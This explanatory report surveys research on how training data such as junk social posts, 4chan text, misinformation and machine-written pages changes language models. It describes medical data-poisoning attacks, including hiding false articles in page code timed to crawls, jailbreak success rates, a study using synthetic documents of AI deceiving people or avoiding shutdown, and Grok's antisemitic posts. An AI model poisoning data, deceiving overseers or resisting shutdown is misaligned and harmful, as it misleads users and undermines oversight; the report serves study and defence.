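Xing and colleagues call the main failure in reasoning "thought-skipping". In their example, a short answer lists two steps, identifying the candidates and comparing their weights. It then names hydrogen and carbon as candidates and gives option B without comparing their weights.

The term also covers answers with no plan and answers with no reasoning. GPT-4o-mini sorted the wrong answers that two models gave when asked to solve ARC-Challenge questions step by step. One model was trained on short posts of any popularity and the other on short, popular posts. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of answers.

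| Failure | Short posts | Short, popular posts |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 120 | 375 |
| Reasoning without a plan | 144 | 53 |
| Planned step left out | 2 | 6 |
| Faulty logic | 2 | 8 |
| Factual error | 134 | 59 |
| All wrong answers | 402 | 501 |

The illustrated failure, in which the model skips a step it planned, is very rare. In most of its failures, the model trained on short, popular posts gave an answer without reasoning. Training on posts selected only for being short caused this far less often, so brevity doesn't fully explain it. The drop in factual errors is not an improvement, because GPT-4o-mini could find such errors only where there was reasoning to check.

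It is plausible that Llama scored lower because it stopped reasoning, but the counts don't prove it. They cover only wrong answers, so we can't tell how often each model answered correctly without reasoning. Skipping reasoning was also common without junk training. The researchers report that over 70% of failures in every case they compared involved no reasoning, which would be at least 229 of the control model's about 327 wrong answers. The Alpaca tuning may be partly responsible, since many of its example answers are brief.

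### Attempts to repair the model

If Llama could still reason and had only stopped writing its reasoning down, prompting it to show its reasoning should restore its score. To test this without further training, the researchers had a critic model point out what was wrong with an answer, such as a missing step, and then had Llama revise it.

When Llama acted as its own critic, it skipped its reasoning less often but got more questions wrong than without the critique. With GPT-4o-mini as the critic, Llama made far fewer mistakes, and after six rounds it skipped reasoning about as rarely as the base model. The first result suggests that the training damaged more than the format of Llama's answers, although an undamaged 8-billion-parameter model might also be a poor critic of its own work. The second result is weaker evidence about Llama, because GPT-4o-mini read the questions and pointed out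 errors of fact and logic, and so supplied some of the ability Llama lacked.

The other repairs involved more training. The researchers raised the number of Alpaca examples from 5,000 to the whole set of about 50,000, which has 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. In separate runs, they trained the damaged model on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4 or 1.2 million tokens of control posts, followed by instruction tuning. The extra Alpaca examples helped more than training on either C4 or the control posts.

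The next table shows how far Llama remained from the base model. The last column is for a Llama model trained on C4 but not on the junk data.

| Test | Gap after junk | Gap after the best repair | Gap after C4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, step by step | 20.0 | 17.3 | 10.6 |
| RULER | 22.9 | 9.0 | 3.6 |
| AdvBench risk | 27.4 | 17.4 | 13.8 |

The best repair closed about 60% of the gap with the base model on RULER and just over a third on AdvBench, but hardly any on step-by-step reasoning. Training on ordinary web text (C4) also leaves Llama well short of the base model. Compared with the C4 model instead, the remaining gaps are roughly 7, 5 and 4 points. This comparison is approximate because the C4 model was trained on the standard 5,000 Alpaca examples.

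Some of the damage is easy to undo with instruction tuning. Immediately after junk training, before any instruction tuning, Llama scored 29.6 on RULER, compared with 80.7 after training on control posts. Tuning on the standard 5,000 instruction examples raised these scores to 71.8 and 90.9, so much of the initial loss was a failure to follow instructions. On ARC-Challenge, however, the same tuning slightly widened the gap between junk and control, from 5.2 points to 7.1.

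For reasoning, preventing the damage worked better than repairing it. Replacing a fifth of the junk with control posts during the original training gave a step-by-step score of 64.1, while the best repair of a model trained on pure junk reached about 60. On RULER, repair scored higher, at about 85 compared with 79 for the mixture.

### Is "lasting" the right word?

Xing and colleagues attribute the remaining gaps to "persistent representational drift", a change in how the model represents information internally. "Persistent" means more here than lasting until the model is trained again, which is true of every effect of training. They infer this drift from the failed attempts to repair the model.

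Those repairs were small and not well suited to the damage. The largest remaining gaps were in careful scientific reasoning and the refusal of harmful requests, which Llama had originally learned through much more extensive post-training. Alpaca, a general set of requests and answers from 2023, was not built to teach either.

The attempted repairs also used very little clean text compared with an ordinary update. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) describes updating models with either 6 billion or 40 billion tokens of filtered educational web pages, followed by instruction tuning and preference training. The smaller set is 2,500 times the size of the largest C4 repair. The paper reports that its models gained new knowledge without catastrophic forgetting, the severe loss of earlier abilities. But those models had not trained on junk first, so the paper doesn't show that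 a repair on that scale would work.

The evidence supports only the claim that a few million tokens of general-purpose training did not undo the damage. The paper's conclusion limits the finding to "the scales we tested", which is close to this claim, but the abstract contains no such limit.

### Peer review, replication and criticism

Xing and colleagues submitted the paper to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference has since completed its decisions, but no decision or reviews for this paper appear to be public. Hong, one of the paper's lead researchers, lists it as a 2025 preprint on an undated personal web page.

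No independent group appears to have published a replication as of December 2026. The experiment is small enough for a university laboratory to repeat. Training several times on each set of posts would show whether the odd results for random posts come from the posts or from chance.

Published criticism has focused more on the borrowed term "brain rot" than on the experiment. Christian Montag and three colleagues argue that the concept, as applied to people, lacks empirical support and could feed moral panics, according to the University of Macau's *New publication questioning the concepts of AI psychosis and brain rot*. Their argument weakens the analogy with human decline that inspired the experiment, but it doesn't change Llama's test scores.

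The closest independent evidence comes from models trained from scratch. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) started with 670 million tokens of web text and added deliberately bad text, in some cases up to eight times as much. The bad text was either made-up words of random letters or documents with their words shuffled. Larger models were surprisingly robust to the random letters, and the shuffled text helped with enough training. After about 11 billion training tokens, a 330-million-parameter model trained with added shuffled text did better than one trained on the original text alone, except when the largest amount was added.

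A model trained only on the original text would have gone through it about 16 times by that point, so even scrambled text may have helped by reducing repetition. This suggests that bad text doesn't always degrade a model. It is consistent with Llama's decline, because Llama had finished its original training and was then trained only on posts.

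## Hostile and partisan posts

The experiment on X posts couldn't isolate the effect of hostility because the angrier posts also differed from the control posts in length and popularity. Other researchers have varied abuse or political slant more directly. A model can learn either through ordinary next-token training, since predicting an insult where people often write one lowers its loss. Whether users see this in its output depends on the model's later training and instructions.

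### Early evidence from Reddit

In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) gave five early language models the first halves of about 100,000 sentences from the web and had each model complete every sentence 25 times. They scored the completions with Perspective, an automatic tool that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. OpenAI's GPT-2 produced at least one toxic completion for 88% of the toxic beginnings and for 48% of the harmless ones.

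OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 8 million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 4.3% of those pages were toxic by the same measure. Gehman and colleagues matched part of this collection with an open copy that records where each link came from. At least 40,000 of the pages had been shared on r/The_Donald, a community Reddit had restricted access to, and 4,000 on r/WhiteRights, which Reddit had banned. GPT-2 was trained on the linked pages, often news articles, and not on the comments under the links, so the finding concerns what Reddit users share more than how they write.

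The researchers also continued training GPT-2 on either toxic or non-toxic pages from the open copy. When the model wrote without a prompt, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts rose from 33% to 93% after training on the toxic pages and fell to 9% after training on the non-toxic ones. Even after training on the non-toxic pages, 59% of toxic prompts still led to at least one toxic completion.

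A model can learn abusive language without training on web text. GPT-1, which OpenAI trained on books, gave toxic completions to harmless beginnings more often than GPT-2 did (60% against 48%). In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on The Pile, leaving out a different part each time. Toxic output fell by 6.2% without the books and by 5.2% without the pages linked from Reddit. It hardly changed without the "social" part, but that part was only about 1% of the text and consisted of chat logs, emails, subtitles and comments from a technology forum, with no posts from a large social network.

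Reddit comments were a primary source for OPT-175B, which Meta built in 2022 to match GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how each thread was turned into a document by keeping only its longest chain of comments. The model was more likely to produce toxic text than GPT-3 or Google's PaLM, but it was also better at recognising hate speech. When given a few worked examples and asked whether statements were racist, sexist or neither, it scored 0.81 out of 1, compared with 0.67 for GPT-3.

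Meta's researchers suspected that unmoderated social media text had increased both tendencies, but they did not train a comparison model without it. They also noted that OpenAI might have added safety controls to the version of GPT-3 they tested. Half of PaLM's training text came from social media conversations, yet it was less toxic than OPT. The amount of social media text therefore can't be the only factor, though the two models also differ in many other ways.

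### Political slant without abuse

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, studied political slant separately from abuse. They collected left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist text from both Reddit and news sites, and used a classifier to remove potentially hateful passages. They then continued training GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, on each of the six collections.

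The researchers measured the effect with the 62 statements of the political compass test, which places people on an economic and a social scale from −10 (left or liberal) to 10 (right or conservative). They gave RoBERTa each statement followed by "I ___ with this statement" and compared the probabilities of words such as "agree" and "disagree" for the blank.

Most shifts were small. The largest came from left-leaning Reddit text, which moved RoBERTa's social score from 2.97 to −3.03. On average, Reddit text moved RoBERTa by 1.60 points on the social scale and 0.61 on the economic one, compared with 0.64 and 0.90 for news. More text and more epochs did not push the model to the extremes. Critics object to the test's vague statements and unclear scoring. A change in the model's most likely word also doesn't show that a chatbot would argue for a different policy.

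The political text also affected how well models detected hate speech. The researchers trained versions of RoBERTa for this task, and the table shows their scores by targeted group, with higher scores being better.

| Target of the hate speech | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 89.9 | 89.8 | 88.8 | 88.0 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 90.2 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 88.4 |
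| Women | 86.8 | 87.4 | 86.4 | 86.0 |
| Men | 85.6 | 86.2 | 86.9 | 83.7 |
| White people | 86.2 | 85.1 | 86.4 | 86.9 |

Feng and colleagues concluded that models trained on left-leaning text were better at detecting hate against minorities, while those trained on right-leaning text were better at detecting hate against dominant groups such as men and white people. The results for minorities fit this conclusion, but the results for men fit it less well, since the model trained on right-leaning Reddit text scored worst of the four. The differences are small, and overall accuracy on this dataset was between 88.3% and 88.8% for all four models. Right-leaning Reddit text did more harm to misinformation detection, lowering accuracy from 88.8% to 86.0%.

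A toxicity filter wouldn't prevent these effects, because the researchers had already removed the text their classifier flagged as hateful. But they didn't test either model as a chatbot after post-training, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the slant a user would encounter.

### What toxicity filters cost

Longpre and colleagues measured the benefits and drawbacks of filtering out abuse. They scored every page of C4 with Perspective, removed the pages above a chosen score and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on the rest. They fine-tuned each model for most of the tests. The table shows percentage changes relative to a model trained on all the pages.

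| Pages removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Score above 0.5 | 75.8% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Score below 0.06 (the least toxic) | 92.2% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

The strictest filter discarded 39% of the text and halved toxic output. It also made the model worse at recognising abuse, which matters to a company that wants to use the model for moderation.

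The drop in question-answering performance may be partly due to having less text, but that can't explain why removing the cleanest 8% of pages improved the results in the last row. Pages with high toxicity scores were on average 2.5 times as long as other C4 pages, and the quality classifier tended to rate them higher, so a toxicity filter may remove some high-quality text along with the toxic text. The researchers trained only one model on each version of the data, so differences of about a percent could be due to chance.

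Filtering for quality is not a substitute for filtering for toxicity. Removing the lowest-quality pages from C4 increased toxic output by 7% to 11%. Removing the highest-quality pages also increased it by about 10%, a result the researchers could not explain.

Perspective also makes systematic mistakes. Gehman and colleagues cite research showing that toxicity detectors overestimate the toxicity of African American English and of sentences that merely mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". A filter with this bias discards harmless posts by people who are often the targets of abusive ones.

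### Adding 4chan on purpose

If exposure to abuse helps a model recognise it, the same exposure might make abuse easier to suppress later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, using posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. They trained 1-billion-parameter models from scratch on a fixed amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, plus varying amounts of 4chan text. The 4chan share ranged from 0% to 25% of the mixture in steps of five percentage points, and they trained two models on each mixture.

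They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. One was a written instruction to be respectful. Another was activation steering, which changes a model's activations, its internal numbers, while it writes. The models have 384 attention heads, components that carry information from one part of a text to another. For each head, the researchers fitted a probe, a simple classifier that draws a boundary between the activations for toxic and harmless text. They then shifted the activations of the 30 heads with the best probes away from the toxic side as the model produced each token. They also tried instruction tuning and preference training on general-purpose datasets.

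The next table gives the average toxicity of the models' output, on a scale from 0 to 100, for 3,000 prompts from each of two tests. One of the tests, Toxigen, contains harmless and hostile statements about 13 demographic groups.

| Treatment | Toxigen, C4 only | Toxigen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
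| Written instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |
| Instruction tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |

Without treatment, the 4chan model was clearly more toxic than the clean model, but it was less toxic whenever both received the same treatment. The difference was large for steering and preference training but very small for instruction tuning. Preference training lowered the 4chan model's Toxigen score by 22 points and the clean model's by only 2.5.

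Steering made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. Strong steering made the 4chan model much worse, raising its loss from 2.62 to 3.23, while weak steering raised it only to 2.65. The clean model needed strong steering to bring its Toxigen score down to 19.8, and this raised its loss to 2.88. The 4chan model with weak steering was both less toxic and better at predicting text than the clean model with strong steering.

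### Why more abuse might be easier to remove

Li and colleagues explain the result by how a model stores concepts. A model appears to represent many concepts as directions in the space of its activations. It has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. The researchers define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, over all j ≠ i

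Here v(i) and v(j) are the directions, each of length 1. The value is 0 if the concept's direction is at right angles to all the others and 1 if it is the same as one of them. If toxicity overlaps with ethnicity, for example, steering away from toxicity also changes what the model writes about ethnicity.

The first experiment used tiny models trained to represent 12 patterns in four dimensions. Even the best possible arrangement leaves an average entanglement of at least √((12 − 4) / (11 × 4)), or about 0.43. When one pattern was rare in the training data, it was more entangled than the others, but its entanglement fell towards their level of around 0.8 as it became more common. Abuse is similarly rare in C4, so a model trained only on C4 may never develop a separate direction for it.

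The evidence from the larger models is less direct. On average, probes were only about 1 percentage point more accurate in the model trained with 25% 4chan text than in the clean model. The most accurate heads, which are the ones steering uses, improved more. However, steering worked best with 10% 4chan text, and the benefit shrank above that. A cleaner representation could explain why some 4chan text helps but not why the benefit shrinks with more, and the researchers leave that question open.

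These are also very small models by current standards. They scored between 31% and 33% on MMLU, only a little above guessing, so the finding that 4chan text did not harm general ability is weak evidence about capable models. Li and colleagues say that developers would have to find the right proportion for their own models by experiment. Nobody has shown that 10% would suit a model trained on 30 trillion tokens, which would then include 3 trillion tokens of 4chan text.

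The safety benefit is uncertain too. The researchers attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, each with added text designed to keep the model from refusing. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance. Without steering, they succeeded about 80% of the time against both. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can turn off the steering, which would leave them with the more toxic model.

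The order of training also limits how far the result applies to social media posts. In this experiment, the model was trained on abusive text before any safety treatment, whereas Llama 3, which became less safe after training on X posts, had already been through post-training.

### Does post-training erase what came before?

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of whether early tendencies survive. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. They gave some models about 1% extra synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly, for example by deceiving people or avoiding shutdown, and gave others the same amount about AI systems that behave well. They then had each model choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios.

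Before post-training, the ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time. This rose to 51% with the extra documents about bad AI and fell to 9% with those about good AI. The bad examples made no difference on questions from other sources, for which the researchers had written no matching documents. On those questions, the ordinary model and the model with bad examples both chose the bad action 40% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%, so neither of these two models had a strong preference.

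After the same instruction tuning and preference training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given good examples. Good behaviour learned in pre-training therefore persisted. But the model given extra bad examples also behaved better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest the same explanation as Li and colleagues, that post-training can more easily target a behaviour the model has seen often. They also found ways of adding bad examples that lastingly increased bad choices, so adding them does not always help.

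A tendency can also persist without showing up in the usual tests. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model and trained each on a different kind of text for the last 500 million tokens of pre-training. One copy was trained on ordinary educational web pages, and another on harmful requests and unsafe draft answers with critiques of those answers. After identical instruction tuning, these two copies refused harmful requests about equally often.

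Preference training then lowered the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained on web pages and by 24.0 in the copy trained on the critiques. General writing about values and model behaviour did little or nothing to protect refusals. The critiques had to come last, and their effect nearly disappeared when they amounted to only a few hundredths of a percent of the earlier training. A short final stage of training on any text might therefore matter much less for a model trained on tens of trillions of tokens.

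Both Lu and colleagues and Li and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public collection of ranked answers, for preference training. This training made the 4chan model much less abusive but made Lu and colleagues' models more willing to answer harmful requests. A model can answer a harmful request politely, so a fall in toxicity scores is poor evidence that post-training has made it safe.

Instruction tuning seems to affect a model's opinions more than preference training does. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked models' positions on value-laden questions during post-training. Instruction tuning largely set the final positions, and preference training on widely used datasets changed them very little, though it could change them when the researchers deliberately widened the gap in values between the preferred and rejected answers. By contrast, in the 4chan result, instruction tuning barely reduced abuse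 and preference training reduced it a lot. Political opinions picked up from forums may therefore be easier to overwrite with ordinary instruction tuning than a habit of insulting people. To test this, researchers would have to put models like those of Feng and colleagues through modern post-training.

### Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025

On 8 July 2025, the version of xAI's Grok that answers users on X praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people with Jewish surnames. xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok's text replies. xAI can train on X posts, but that alone does not show that such training caused the episode.

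xAI gave a different explanation on 12 July. It blamed a software update, active for about 16 hours, that had brought old instructions back into use. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend "people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human. According to xAI, these instructions made Grok follow the lead of earlier posts in a thread, even extremist ones, and the underlying language model was not the cause. A separate line in Grok's published instructions had told it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported. xAI had added that line a few days earlier and removed it on 8 July.

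Grok's replies depend on its parameters, its instructions and the posts in its input. If xAI's account is right, the behaviour appeared and disappeared with the update while the parameters stayed the same, so the instructions and the live posts best explain why it happened on that day.

That doesn't rule out the possibility that training contributed. A model's parameters determine how it responds to an instruction to be blunt, and many models would presumably criticise a politician more readily than they would praise Hitler. Training on X posts could have made Grok more likely to continue a hostile thread in the same tone, but so could weak safety training or abusive text from elsewhere on the web. To separate these causes, xAI would have to give the same instructions and threads to two versions of Grok, one trained with X posts and one without. Its explanation included no such comparison,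 and the company had an interest in blaming a fault it had already fixed.

A smaller incident the following week had a clearer cause. When users asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname, it sometimes gave an answer based on the "MechaHitler" posts. xAI explained that the model had no surname, so it had searched the internet and found jokes about the earlier incident. Removing hostile posts from the training data would not have prevented this, because the model found the jokes online while preparing its reply.

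## False claims and machine-written text

Grok 4 gave a false surname that it took from jokes it found online while preparing a reply. A model can also learn a false statement in training and repeat it later without searching. Public social media posts and low-quality web pages are a source of false statements in both cases. Language models also write a growing share of these posts and pages, and a model trained on machine-written text can lose knowledge of rare things even if every sentence in that text is true.

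### Glue on pizza

In May 2024, Google gave all its US users AI Overviews, which are summaries of search results written by a language model. One overview advised adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick, an idea from an old joke on Reddit. MediaPost's *Google Blames 'Data Voids' For Nonsensical Search Results* reported that some of the odd answers came from decade-old comments written as spoofs.

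Google's blog post about the errors, *AI Overviews*, explains that the feature searches the web and shows only information that top results support. Almost nobody had written seriously about how many rocks a person should eat, so the system relied on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished. Google made more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire and on user-written content that could give misleading advice. None of the changes listed in the post involved retraining the model.

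The glue advice therefore doesn't show that training on Reddit had taught the model to recommend putting glue on food. To check, Google could have asked the model the same question with search turned off. The advice should then disappear unless the model had learned it in training. Deleting the original joke also fixes the error only if the model retrieved it.

### How a repeated claim becomes an answer

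Pre-training does not check whether a statement is true. Suppose 100 pages discuss magnets and arthritis, and 66 of them say that magnets relieve the pain. A model that fits these pages perfectly will continue a sentence on the subject with that claim about 66% of the time. With 1,000 pages split the same way, the model would learn the split more reliably, but the probability would still be about 66%. Post-training can make the model more careful.

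This suggests that the ratio of supporting to opposing pages matters more than the number of supporting pages. Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, found some evidence for this in ordinary training text, with no false claims planted for the experiment. They searched three open datasets for 12 disputed or debunked medical claims. For each claim, they took up to 100 pages on which the two key terms appeared close together and had GPT-4o judge whether each page supported the claim. The table shows results for Dolma, a dataset of 2.3 trillion tokens. The percentages leave out pages that took no clear position.

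| Claim | Share of pages in support | Estimated supporting pages |
|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy treats arthritis | 66% | 330 |
| Fluoride in drinking water raises cancer risk | 61% | 5,000 |
| Gerson therapy (a special diet) treats cancer | 52% | 7,200 |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 |
| Ivermectin treats COVID | 30% | 27,000 |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 |

The claims about magnets and microchips had the same number of supporting pages in Dolma. When the researchers asked directly for evidence of microchips in vaccines, every model denied the claim. But none of the three models with known training data denied that magnets help arthritis or that fluoride raises cancer risk, the two claims with the highest support overall. Across all the claims, support in a model's answers followed the ratio more closely than the number of supporting pages.

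The wording of the question also affected how often models supported false claims. When Jia and colleagues asked whether there was any evidence for a claim, four general-purpose models supported it in 10% of their answers. This rose to 31% when the question assumed the claim was true, as in "How do vaccines contain microchips?" This is probably because people who write about how something works usually believe that it does, so a question that assumes the claim resembles the pages that support it. Models with extra biomedical training still supported the claims in 17% and 27% of their answers.

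The study can show only an association. It covered 12 claims, one researcher classified the answers, and the four models gave only 48 answers to each type of question. The supporting pages were mostly from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few were from research papers or medical encyclopedias. A developer could therefore reduce this kind of misinformation by choosing sources more carefully, without checking each statement.

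*On Fact and Frequency* (2025) describes a similar association in models' judgments. The more common a model estimated a statement to be, the less likely it was to call the statement false. Rewording a false claim to express uncertainty also changed the model's verdict in about a quarter of cases. That isn't necessarily a mistake, because a sentence such as "some people think it may be true" has no clear truth value. But rumours on social media often take this form, so a filter that uses a model to detect false statements could miss many of them.

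### How small a dose can do harm

Alber and colleagues tested how little false text it takes to change a model's medical answers. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, January 2025), they planted AI-generated medical misinformation in The Pile. Replacing 0.001% of the training tokens, or one million out of 100 billion, increased harmful answers by 4.8% (Futurism, *Poison the AI Well*).

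*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of AI, reports that the poisoned models' scores on standard language benchmarks stayed the same. According to NYU Langone, where the research team works, the most popular open benchmarks for medical models also did not detect the poisoned ones. A few false claims can change a model's answers on one subject without affecting its score on an exam that covers hundreds of others.

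The researchers chose the topics and deliberately inserted text they had written to mislead on them, so the result shows how sensitive a model can be to a small amount of such text. It doesn't measure the harm from ordinary web text, where false claims are spread over many subjects and are often contradicted by accurate pages. Even on the supposed link between vaccines and autism, Dolma has about 100,000 pages that dispute the claim and 46,000 that support it, by the ratio in the table.

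An attacker could still reproduce the insertion outside a laboratory by hiding false articles in a page's code, where readers would not see them, and timing the change to coincide with a known crawl, according to NYU Langone. As a defence, Alber and colleagues compared models' answers with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful content, though roughly one in five of its warnings was a false alarm.

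### Real posts about the Australian bushfires

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained models on excerpts from real misleading posts. In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during that season's bushfires. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

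The researchers continued training a Qwen3.5 model on 256,000 tokens of text, 1.76% of which came from 100 passages in the posts. In one control condition, they replaced these passages with corrected versions, and in the other, with neutral text. They trained three models in each condition and gave each model 12 requests for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. None of the requests contained the false claim, and 10 did not mention arson.

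In 15 of 36 answers, the models trained on the misleading posts stated that people had been arrested for arson. Those trained on corrected posts did so in 3 answers, and those trained on neutral text in 1. The three models trained on the misleading posts gave 2, 5 and 8 such answers, while no control model gave more than one. Only 7 of the 15 false answers included the original number, 183, so a search for it would have missed more than half of them. Others gave 13, 18 or 133 arrests.

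In a second experiment, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new passages that varied the number and the wording separately. Passages with the correct number, 24, but the phrase "arrests for arson" led to false statements about arrests in 7 of 12 answers. Passages with the inflated number, 183, but accurate wording about charges led to no false statements about arrests, though 5 of 12 answers repeated the number. The models could learn the misleading story and the inflated number independently, so correcting only the number in a training set would leave the story in place.

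The same paper tests how much a learned falsehood affects decisions. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on a set of false statements, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", repeating each one 1,000 times. The models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 96% to 100% of direct comparisons. A fixed program then chose a country's capital from eight cards, using only a model's answers to yes-or-no questions about groups of cities. It chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements. Comparing probabilities directly can therefore exaggerate how much a learned falsehood will affect later decisions.

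Checking whether a model prefers the true answer can also miss damage. In one experiment, models trained on false statements in place of the true ones were then trained further on the correct facts. They now preferred the true capital at least 96% of the time, but the program using them chose correctly in only 10.8% of games, about the rate expected from guessing. With models that had received the same correction but had never seen the false statements, it chose correctly 88.4% of the time. When the false statements had been added alongside true ones, accuracy after correction was 82.7%. Web text is closer to this mixture, since a false claim online seldom replaces every true one.

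General exam scores were again a poor indicator of damage from false claims. A Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters lost 4.4 points on MMLU after training on false claims about capitals, but it lost 4.1 after the same training on true ones. Without this control, nearly all of the decline would have been wrongly attributed to misinformation.

### How much text models now write

Language models make it easy to add hundreds of pages supporting one side of a disputed claim, which could change the ratio between the two sides that a later model learns. There is now a lot of machine-written text, most of it produced for more ordinary purposes.

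The best measurement for the web comes from *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study of 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. The researchers ran the text through Open Pangram, a model trained to distinguish human from machine writing by word choice and sentence structure. In July 2026, 10% of the pages showed significant signs that AI had written or edited them. In early 2026, the share was about 9% on .com domains, 5% on .org domains and 1% on .edu and .gov domains.

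Old pages keep the overall figure low. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was 35%. Only 10% to 15% of pages in a crawl have a date that a program can read, and these may not be typical. But Dolezal and colleagues (2026) also found 35% for newly published websites, using a different archive.

Detectors make errors in both directions. Open Pangram flagged about 1% of pages from 2021 and 2022, when there was hardly any AI text, so most of those were probably false alarms. Pew Research Center also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's more accurate commercial detector, and the two detectors agreed on 96% of them. Most pages are human-written and easy to agree on, so the 96% overstates how well the detectors agree about AI text. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.61. Together, these figures imply that both detectors flagged only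 a little under half of the pages that at least one of them flagged. The estimated overall share of AI text is much more reliable than the label on any single page.

Common Crawl contains few pages that require a login, so it covers little social media. Pangram measured AI-generated text there separately, using a browser extension that scans posts as people scroll. PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* describes a sample of 1,002,627 posts of at least 50 words, from users who agreed to share their data. The table shows the percentage of posts that Pangram's detector classified as entirely AI-generated between April and June 2026, according to The Decoder's *LinkedIn is the undisputed king of long-form AI slop*.

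| Platform | 50 to 250 words | More than 250 words |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 30 | 41 |
| Medium | 28 | 31 |
| X | 9 | 29 |
| Reddit | 3 | 13 |
| Substack | 12 | 10 |

These figures describe what the extension's users saw in their feeds, which depends on whom they follow and what each platform promotes. People who install an AI detector are unlikely to be typical users. Pangram sells detection software, so it benefits from public concern about machine-written text. The sample leaves out most standard posts on X because they have room for only about 50 words. An error rate of 1% would hardly affect LinkedIn's 41%, but it could account for a third of Reddit's 3%.

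Estimates from other companies differ widely. Originality AI, a rival, analysed 8,795 LinkedIn posts of more than 100 words and classified 54% of such posts as likely AI-generated by October 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Has Silently Taken Over LinkedIn*. The true share is unlikely to have fallen by 2026, so the difference probably comes from the detectors, the samples and what each company counts as AI-generated.

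In the experiments on X posts, long posts did less damage to Llama than short ones, but keeping only long posts may increase the share of machine-written text. In Pangram's sample, 29% of the long posts on X were machine-written, compared with 9% of the shorter ones. Reddit replies were 98% human-written, so comment threads are a safer source of human text than standalone posts. Quality filters may not help remove machine-written text, because some, such as the DCLM classifier, give higher scores to text that resembles conversations with GPT-4.

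### How a rare topic disappears

Model collapse is the decline of generative models over several generations as each trains on more text generated by earlier ones. The best-known demonstration is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), published in Nature. Each new model trained on the previous model's output, which replaced the earlier data, as Tramel (2026) stresses in *Synthetic Data Powering Pretraining*. Rare events in the original data disappeared from the models' output, and the rest became more uniform.

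Suppose a training set has 1,000 texts, of which 5 are about a rare disease. The first model learns this share exactly and writes 1,000 new texts. On average, 5 of them will cover the disease, but chance may make it 7 or 3. The second model trains only on the new texts, so if 3 of them cover the disease, it learns a share of 3 in 1,000. If the number reaches zero, the next model has no texts about the disease to learn from and can't bring the topic back.

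The chance of losing the topic in one generation is (1 − 0.005)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. If only 2 texts are left, it rises to 13.5%. The chance that the topic has disappeared is about 21% after 5 generations, 42% after 10 and 63% after 20. Rare knowledge is lost first, since a topic with 100 texts would almost certainly survive all 20 generations.

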